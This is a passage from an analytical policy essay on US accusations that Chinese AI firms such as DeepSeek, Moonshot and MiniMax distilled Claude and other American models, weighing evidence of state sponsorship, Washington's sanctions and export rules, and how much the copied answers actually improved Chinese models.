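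One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of training data begins. If this is true, the ministry knows that companies collect such data, and a general order from the state is less likely, because companies acting on orders would have less need to ask what was allowed.

State investment in a company is poor evidence that the state directed its campaign. Government-backed funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Z.AI in 2025, and a Shanghai state investment company has put money into StepFun. DeepSeek, by contrast, grew out of a hedge fund that paid for its early work, and Alibaba's shares trade in New York. If state investment had driven the campaigns, the companies with the most of it might have started first or copied the most. But the agencies' account begins with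 DeepSeek, and the largest campaign Anthropic has described is Alibaba's. Six companies are too few to prove much, and state support can take other forms, such as cheap electricity or computing power. Even a large subsidy to a company would not show that the state sponsored its campaign without evidence that some of the money was meant for it.

Another common argument for state sponsorship is based on China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, so Beijing could demand a company's help, and the company would find it hard to refuse. But the law applies to every Chinese company, including those that nobody accuses of distillation, so it isn't evidence that any particular company received such a demand. It is also far from clear that training a commercial chatbot counts as intelligence work.

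Mahmood (2026) made a stronger claim to the House select committee on China in April. In *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, he said that Chinese companies' successes were part of an "illicit, state-backed campaign". Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. When he discusses distillation, he describes work by companies and university laboratories, and names no ministry or intelligence service that took part. His evidence of the state's role comes from other kinds of case, including Salt Typhoon's break-ins, phishing e-mails to OpenAI's staff, and Linwei Ding's conviction for economic espionage, which the judge threw out four months later. These cases show, to varying degrees, that China's government wants American technology and has hackers who can look for it, but not that it was behind the requests to Claude.

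### Military use

The best evidence that the Chinese state benefits from the results concerns DeepSeek. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, which found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. It also quotes US officials saying DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations.

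The contracts are weaker evidence than they seem, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. A military supplier in any country can download a model and build on it without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. The officials allege that DeepSeek deliberately helped the state, but they have not published their evidence. Sponsorship would also require help in the other direction, from the state to DeepSeek.

A military contract with an AI company doesn't by itself show that the state sponsored the company's copying of other models. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and Elon Musk has admitted that xAI trained models on OpenAI's output, but few people would conclude that the US government sponsored the copying. Chinese military use is still a serious concern for Washington, because a capable model used by China's army has the same effects whether or not the army asked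 for it.

### What companies would do anyway

The companies had commercial reasons to distil American models, whether or not Beijing wanted them to. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that reusing American models' answers appeals to developers short of computing power, which US export controls have made scarce in China.

The grey market in access to American models also pays for itself. Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Chinese customers pay as much as 70–90% less than the official price for Claude. Resellers can charge so little partly because they collect free credits from accounts they register in bulk, share subscriptions among customers, and sometimes substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer paid for. Uren calls the logs they sell for distillation a by-product. A company could therefore buy Claude's answers from a reseller that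 would exist even without distillation, and neither would need the state's help.

Similar copying happens elsewhere, and not only at xAI. Mahmood notes that OpenAI has seen distillation attacks from Russia. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The university is a state institution, so a loose definition would make this state-sponsored distillation. The same definition would cover Muennighoff's project to distil Gemini, because the University of Washington, which took part, is also public. In both cases, the academics seem to have been doing ordinary research.

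Commercial motives are enough to explain the campaigns, so the campaigns alone are little evidence of state involvement. These motives do not rule out a state role, because a government may encourage or order companies to do something that is also profitable.

### The i-Soon case

i-Soon, a private hacking company in China, shows what stronger evidence looks like. In February 2024 someone posted hundreds of its internal files online, including contracts, staff chats, product manuals and lists of victims. They showed a company that competed for government contracts and whose employees grumbled about their pay. In March 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

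According to the prosecutors, i-Soon sometimes broke into computers at the request of that ministry or of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. At other times it chose its own targets and tried to sell what it had stolen. It dealt with at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries and charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each e-mail inbox it broke into. No court has tested these allegations at trial, but the leaked files broadly support them.

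i-Soon therefore has no single place on Healey's scale. A break-in that a ministry requested was state-ordered, and would probably meet the test in Article 8. One that i-Soon carried out on its own initiative was not, even if a ministry bought the data the next day. The ready market still encouraged such break-ins, and a government that regularly buys stolen data can't plausibly claim to have only ignored the theft. Each operation needs its own evidence of who asked for it and who paid.

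For an AI company, comparable evidence would be a government contract or tender specifying a particular American model's abilities, or a grant that paid for access through resellers. Messages in which an official chose the model to copy would also help, as would records showing that an agency supplied the accounts or received the collected answers. The House investigation's classified annex may contain such evidence, but no public source reports that it does. A leak could also count against sponsorship, for example if it showed executives hiding the campaigns from regulators.

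### What Washington has done

So far the US government has issued warnings about distillation and tightened its controls on chips. In its April memorandum, it promised to share information with American developers, help them develop good defences, and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren mocks this last promise as a commitment to explore measures without taking any. Collins reports in *‘Extraction and distillation’* that the State Department then sent a cable asking its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and was meant to prepare for possible further action.

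The US government has come close to imposing sanctions at least once. In mid-June Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it. The administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. On 23 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies whose covert distillation amounted to intellectual-property theft. CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found that no such listing had followed by mid-October. When Reuters asked about distillation in mid-November, the Commerce Department referred it to earlier statements, including Bessent's. There is no public sign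 of such a listing by early December either. The sanctions imposed in October concerned Ding's theft from Google.

This restraint does not show that the government doubts its own accusations. A listing requires only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. According to Just Security, the documented facts appear to meet this standard for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The US government would not have to prove that the Chinese government was involved, nor would it need the proof of intent or knowledge that was missing from the espionage case against Ding.

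Z.AI has been on the Entity List since January 2025, when the Commerce Department accused it of helping to modernise China's military. If the agencies are right that Z.AI distilled American models in 2026, the listing did not prevent it. The list controls exports to a company, and a company that buys Claude's answers through a reseller isn't importing anything. According to Just Security, listed Chinese companies have also created new subsidiaries within weeks to get around the restrictions, and a listing alone doesn't cover the foreign data centres where some of them train their models.

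A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November does cover some of those data centres. It requires licences for certain overseas operators that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Under guidance issued on 1 December, some existing operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, sources told Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule could hurt the accused companies more than a public accusation, but it applies to them because of where they are headquartered, regardless of whether they distilled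 anything or who told them to.

The rule took effect on the last day of an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had been due to meet. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip curbs among the tests facing a fragile détente. Washington was willing to take that risk, so fear of upsetting Beijing can't fully explain the lack of US sanctions over distillation, although naming individual companies might be more provocative than a general rule. The House bill on model theft would require the government to address Beijing's role directly by making an official finding on state assistance.

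## How much copying contributed to Chinese models

A company may gain little from copying an American model, whether it acts on its own initiative or on a government's orders. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI claim that distillation is "the critical core" of the six companies' model development, not a supplement to it, and that it cut their costs and made development significantly faster. In February, Anthropic made the milder claim that recent advances by the companies it accused depended "in significant part" on American models.

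In the White House memorandum of April, Kratsios made a more modest claim about the results. He wrote, as quoted by Asia Times, that the copied models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they can look comparable on selected benchmarks. Both claims could be true, because a company may rely heavily on a method that works only moderately well. But the agencies infer the importance of distillation from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but do not measure how much it improved their models.

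### Billions of tokens against trillions

Anthropic counted exchanges with Claude, not tokens, so any estimate of the number of tokens depends on the average length of an exchange. The totals in the table are based on an assumed average of 2,000 tokens. The table compares them with the sizes of two training sets. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The fine-tuning set of Olmo 3, an open American model, has 20 billion tokens, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects article by Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3.

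| Company | Tokens, at 2,000 per exchange | Compared with all of V3's training text | Compared with Olmo 3's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.3 billion | 0.002% | 1.5% |
| Moonshot | 7 billion | 0.05% | 34% |
| MiniMax | 26 billion | 0.18% | 130% |
| Alibaba | 58 billion | 0.39% | 288% |

Next to V3's training text, even Alibaba's total is tiny. Next to a fine-tuning set, only DeepSeek's is.

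Lambert assumes much longer exchanges, of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives 150–400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. He thinks that amount could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but considers DeepSeek's share negligible. The agencies describe "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" for all six companies, which suggests exchanges of a few thousand tokens, though "billions" is imprecise. Long exchanges may also consist largely of the customer's own text, such as a program to be fixed.

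The counts could be too low because they leave out exchanges that Anthropic did not detect and the customer logs that Uren says resellers sell to model developers. They could also be too high, since they may include ordinary programming work that was not used to train any model.

A small amount of data can have a large effect if it comes late in training. DeepSeek reports that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours of training, or 0.18%. This stage turned a model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions.

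DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 shows how much a model can gain from fine-tuning on a small set of examples. The company built R1 on V3-Base, the version of V3 before fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that V3-Base scored 15.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. A copy trained by reinforcement learning alone, called R1-Zero, reached 77.9%. DeepSeek then used R1-Zero to write thousands of worked examples, had people and another of its models clean them up, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of V3-Base on them. That copy scored 59.0%, so a brief round of fine-tuning produced about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero made in a long run of reinforcement learning.

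A company that got such examples from a competitor could skip much of that long run. But R1-Zero reached the higher score without any examples, so a company with a strong base model and enough chips doesn't need them.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek calculated the training cost of V3 by multiplying its GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The total was $5.576 million: $5.328 million for the main training run, $238,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and $10,000 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek said this excludes earlier research and trial experiments. Commentators often cite the total as the cost of R1, whose additional training cost $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

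Trial experiments can use more computing time than the final version of a training stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes testing four settings for one stage of fine-tuning, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The tests took 36,864 GPU-hours in total, more than seven times what DeepSeek lists for all of V3's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The agencies object that the published figure also omits "the true cost" of data that DeepSeek acquired by distillation. If they mean the price of the data, the omission is small. V3's fine-tuning set contained 1.5 million examples. If DeepSeek had bought each one as a 2,000-token answer at $15 per million tokens, the set would have cost $45,000, less than 1% of the published figure.

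The agencies may instead mean what it would have cost to produce the same data without an American model. That could be far more, since it might include part of the cost of developing such a model. But companies don't normally count their suppliers' research as their own expense. DeepSeek's account also implies that it bought no answers at this stage. The company says an internal R1 model wrote the reasoning examples and its older V2.5 model wrote the others, which people then checked. Outsiders can't verify this, and it doesn't show where V2.5 got its own abilities.

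The GPU-hours are plausible. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations in a training run at

C = 6 · N · D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D the number of tokens. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so C is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gets 2.9 × 10²⁴ from its own formulas and converts this into about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million.

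*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train, about 11 times as many as V3. Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, also about 11 times as many as V3. V3's design can therefore account for most of the saving in computing power without distillation. It does not explain why V3 performed as well as Llama or better. That may depend partly on the training data.

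### What DeepSeek told Nature's reviewers

R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees at Nature that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model was trained on web data, including any AI-generated text already there.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper, says that DeepSeek trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books. The company noticed that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, which might have indirectly passed on some of those models' knowledge. It says it did not intentionally add synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of the main training run.

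DeepSeek's denial to the referees, as reported, covers OpenAI's reasoning examples and R1. It does not cover Claude or Gemini, the use of an American model to grade answers, or anything DeepSeek released later. According to Just Security, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models and obtain outputs for distillation". Both statements could be accurate if those outputs went into experiments or models other than R1.

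DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so the referees could judge whether the method was credible but not what went into the model. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure R1 had not learned from OpenAI's examples. Based on other developers' attempts to replicate the method, he thought it was probably good enough to work without them. Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati, told Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". A critic complains in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* that the main text of DeepSeek's paper describes the training data in a single sentence.

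### Traces of another model

Chinese models sometimes introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, attributes this to fine-tuning on Claude's answers and reasoning. A model trained to predict Claude's text also learns phrases that often occur in it, including the name. But the web is full of conversations with chatbots, and a model could learn a name from those even if its developer never collected answers from another model. A wrong name is therefore fair evidence that the training data included another model's text, but it doesn't show how much there was, who put it there or whether it improved the model. The absence of wrong names proves even less, since a developer who copied can find and delete them with a simple search.

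Statistical tests look for subtler traces, such as characteristic words, sentence patterns or the probabilities a model gives to different continuations. The tester compares the suspected student with the alleged teacher and with other models that had no access to the teacher. If a suspect's answers resembled Claude's in 70% of cases, that would not be strong evidence of copying if an unconnected model's answers did so in 65%. Finding unconnected models is difficult now that so much AI-written text is online.

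Even a clear match may reveal little about ability. A test based on style would easily have caught the student models that Gudibande's team trained on ChatGPT's conversations, but it would not have shown whether the copying had improved their abilities. That would require comparing their abilities before and after the training.

### Other explanations for the gains

R1-Zero is the best public evidence that a Chinese company could make large gains in reasoning without buying answers from American models. The evidence is not perfectly clean, because reinforcement learning needs some early successes to build on. According to Kambhampati in Science News, it is enough if the right answer is among the model's 15 or so most probable guesses. OpenAI answers in the web data used to train R1-Zero's base model, V3-Base, may have helped it guess correctly.

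The R1 paper also provides little evidence about the skills at issue in the later accusations. DeepSeek rewarded R1 mainly for solving problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics and programming puzzles. The company acknowledged that R1 could not use tools such as search engines. It also said it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where R1 was not much better than V3. Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba allegedly targeted Claude's coding skills and, in some cases, its use of software tools. The three companies may have developed these skills through the same kind of reinforcement learning, but R1's results do not show that they did.

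The lag between Chinese and American models is another possible clue. The research institute Epoch AI found that Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average since 2023, Just Security reports. Researchers calculate such a lag as the time between the first American model reaching a given score and the first Chinese model doing so. Most leading Chinese models are open, so the figure also roughly measures how far open models lag behind closed ones.

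One would expect a lag of several months whether Chinese companies copied each new American model after its release or worked independently with far fewer chips. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that puts the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74% and China's at 14%.

Changes in the lag would be more informative than its average. If distillation had become the core of Chinese development, the lag should have shrunk after late 2024, when the agencies say the campaigns began, and it should grow again whenever American developers block access. But better chips or methods could also change the lag, so even this evidence would not be conclusive.

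Sources also disagree on the size of the performance gap. WTOP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) cites a Stanford University report that the gap has "effectively closed". Lambert thinks the way Chinese companies approach benchmarks makes their models look somewhat closer than they are, which fits the White House's remark about selected benchmarks.

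Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that companies with little computing power are unlikely to find new methods much faster than companies with more. If so, those that keep up are probably imitating others. But they can do much of that by reading research papers, without querying an American model.

### Why specialists disagree

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes the best case that distillation matters little. It argues that training on another model's answers mostly gives a model a start, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Another model's answers are useless and even harmful in that phase, because the training has to work on what the model itself writes. The usual difficulties are building varied exercises and reliable ways to check answers, which a company has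 to do for itself.

Without a teacher model, a company could have its own model try each problem many times and train it on the successful attempts, but this takes more computing power. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts needs 50 attempts on average to produce one correct answer, while a teacher that succeeds 80% of the time needs 1.25.

A company could also pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. The Zyphra essay points out that American developers spend billions of dollars on this and says there is no reason why China could not do the same. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent companies most because large technology groups have plenty of their own data.

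Lambert adds that a teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. But he thinks distillation can greatly improve skills that a company has not yet learned to train, and he considered Claude an especially valuable teacher of agentic work (long tasks that a model does with little supervision) in early 2026. Zyphra distils other companies' models, and Lambert's team used models it did not own to produce training data for Olmo 3. Both Zyphra and Lambert have an interest in keeping the practice acceptable, but they also have more direct experience of it than most of the accusers.

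Wildeford and Bearman make the best case for the other side in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. They point out that a copyist can have the teacher model clean up existing data as well as grade answers, which saves expensive work. The benefits can also compound, because a company that acquires a better coding model can use it to write its training software, run tests and prepare data for the next model.

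Wildeford and Bearman also warn that distillation makes Chinese companies look more independent than they are. They compare this with the Cold War "missile gap", when American policymakers wrongly believed the Soviet Union had overtaken them. But they accept that Chinese companies make genuine advances, and call the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed". Just Security, which argues for sanctions, also concedes that outsiders cannot easily measure how much a campaign improved a model.

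The two sides mostly agree that distillation saves time and computing power, especially for skills new to a company. They disagree about how much it helps and for how long. Neither offers evidence that the accused companies would have achieved little without it, which is what the phrase "critical core" implies.

### Training the same model twice

A company could measure the contribution directly by training two copies of the same base model in the same way, except that one copy would never see the disputed answers. Suppose the base model scores 40 on a new set of programming tests, the copy trained with the answers scores 70, and the copy trained without them scores 62. Leaving out the answers would then have reduced the gain from 30 points to 22.

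Even those 8 points might overstate the benefit, because a company without access to Claude would look for other data. A third copy should therefore be trained on the best replacement the company could produce, such as answers from its own models or from paid experts. If that copy scored 68, Claude's answers would have added only 2 points and saved the company the time and money needed to produce the replacement.

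DeepSeek's own figures suggest that this would be affordable. V3's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning cost about $10,000 in computing power, and R1's additional training cost $294,000. Removing the influence of American models from the base model would be much harder, because the company would have to find the text those models generated among 14.8 trillion tokens and then repeat a training run that cost over $5 million.

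None of the accused companies is known to have published such a comparison, and a company that denies distilling has little reason to make one. Anthropic could run a partial version, because it has records of the exchanges it attributes to the companies. It also says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic could take an open Chinese model from before the campaigns, fine-tune one copy on those exchanges and another on answers from a freely available model, and publish both sets of scores. Research that Anthropic described in September may have included something similar, but the company gave no figures. Such a test would show how much Claude's answers could have helped, but finding out how much they did help would require knowing which answers the Chinese companies kept and what else they trained on.
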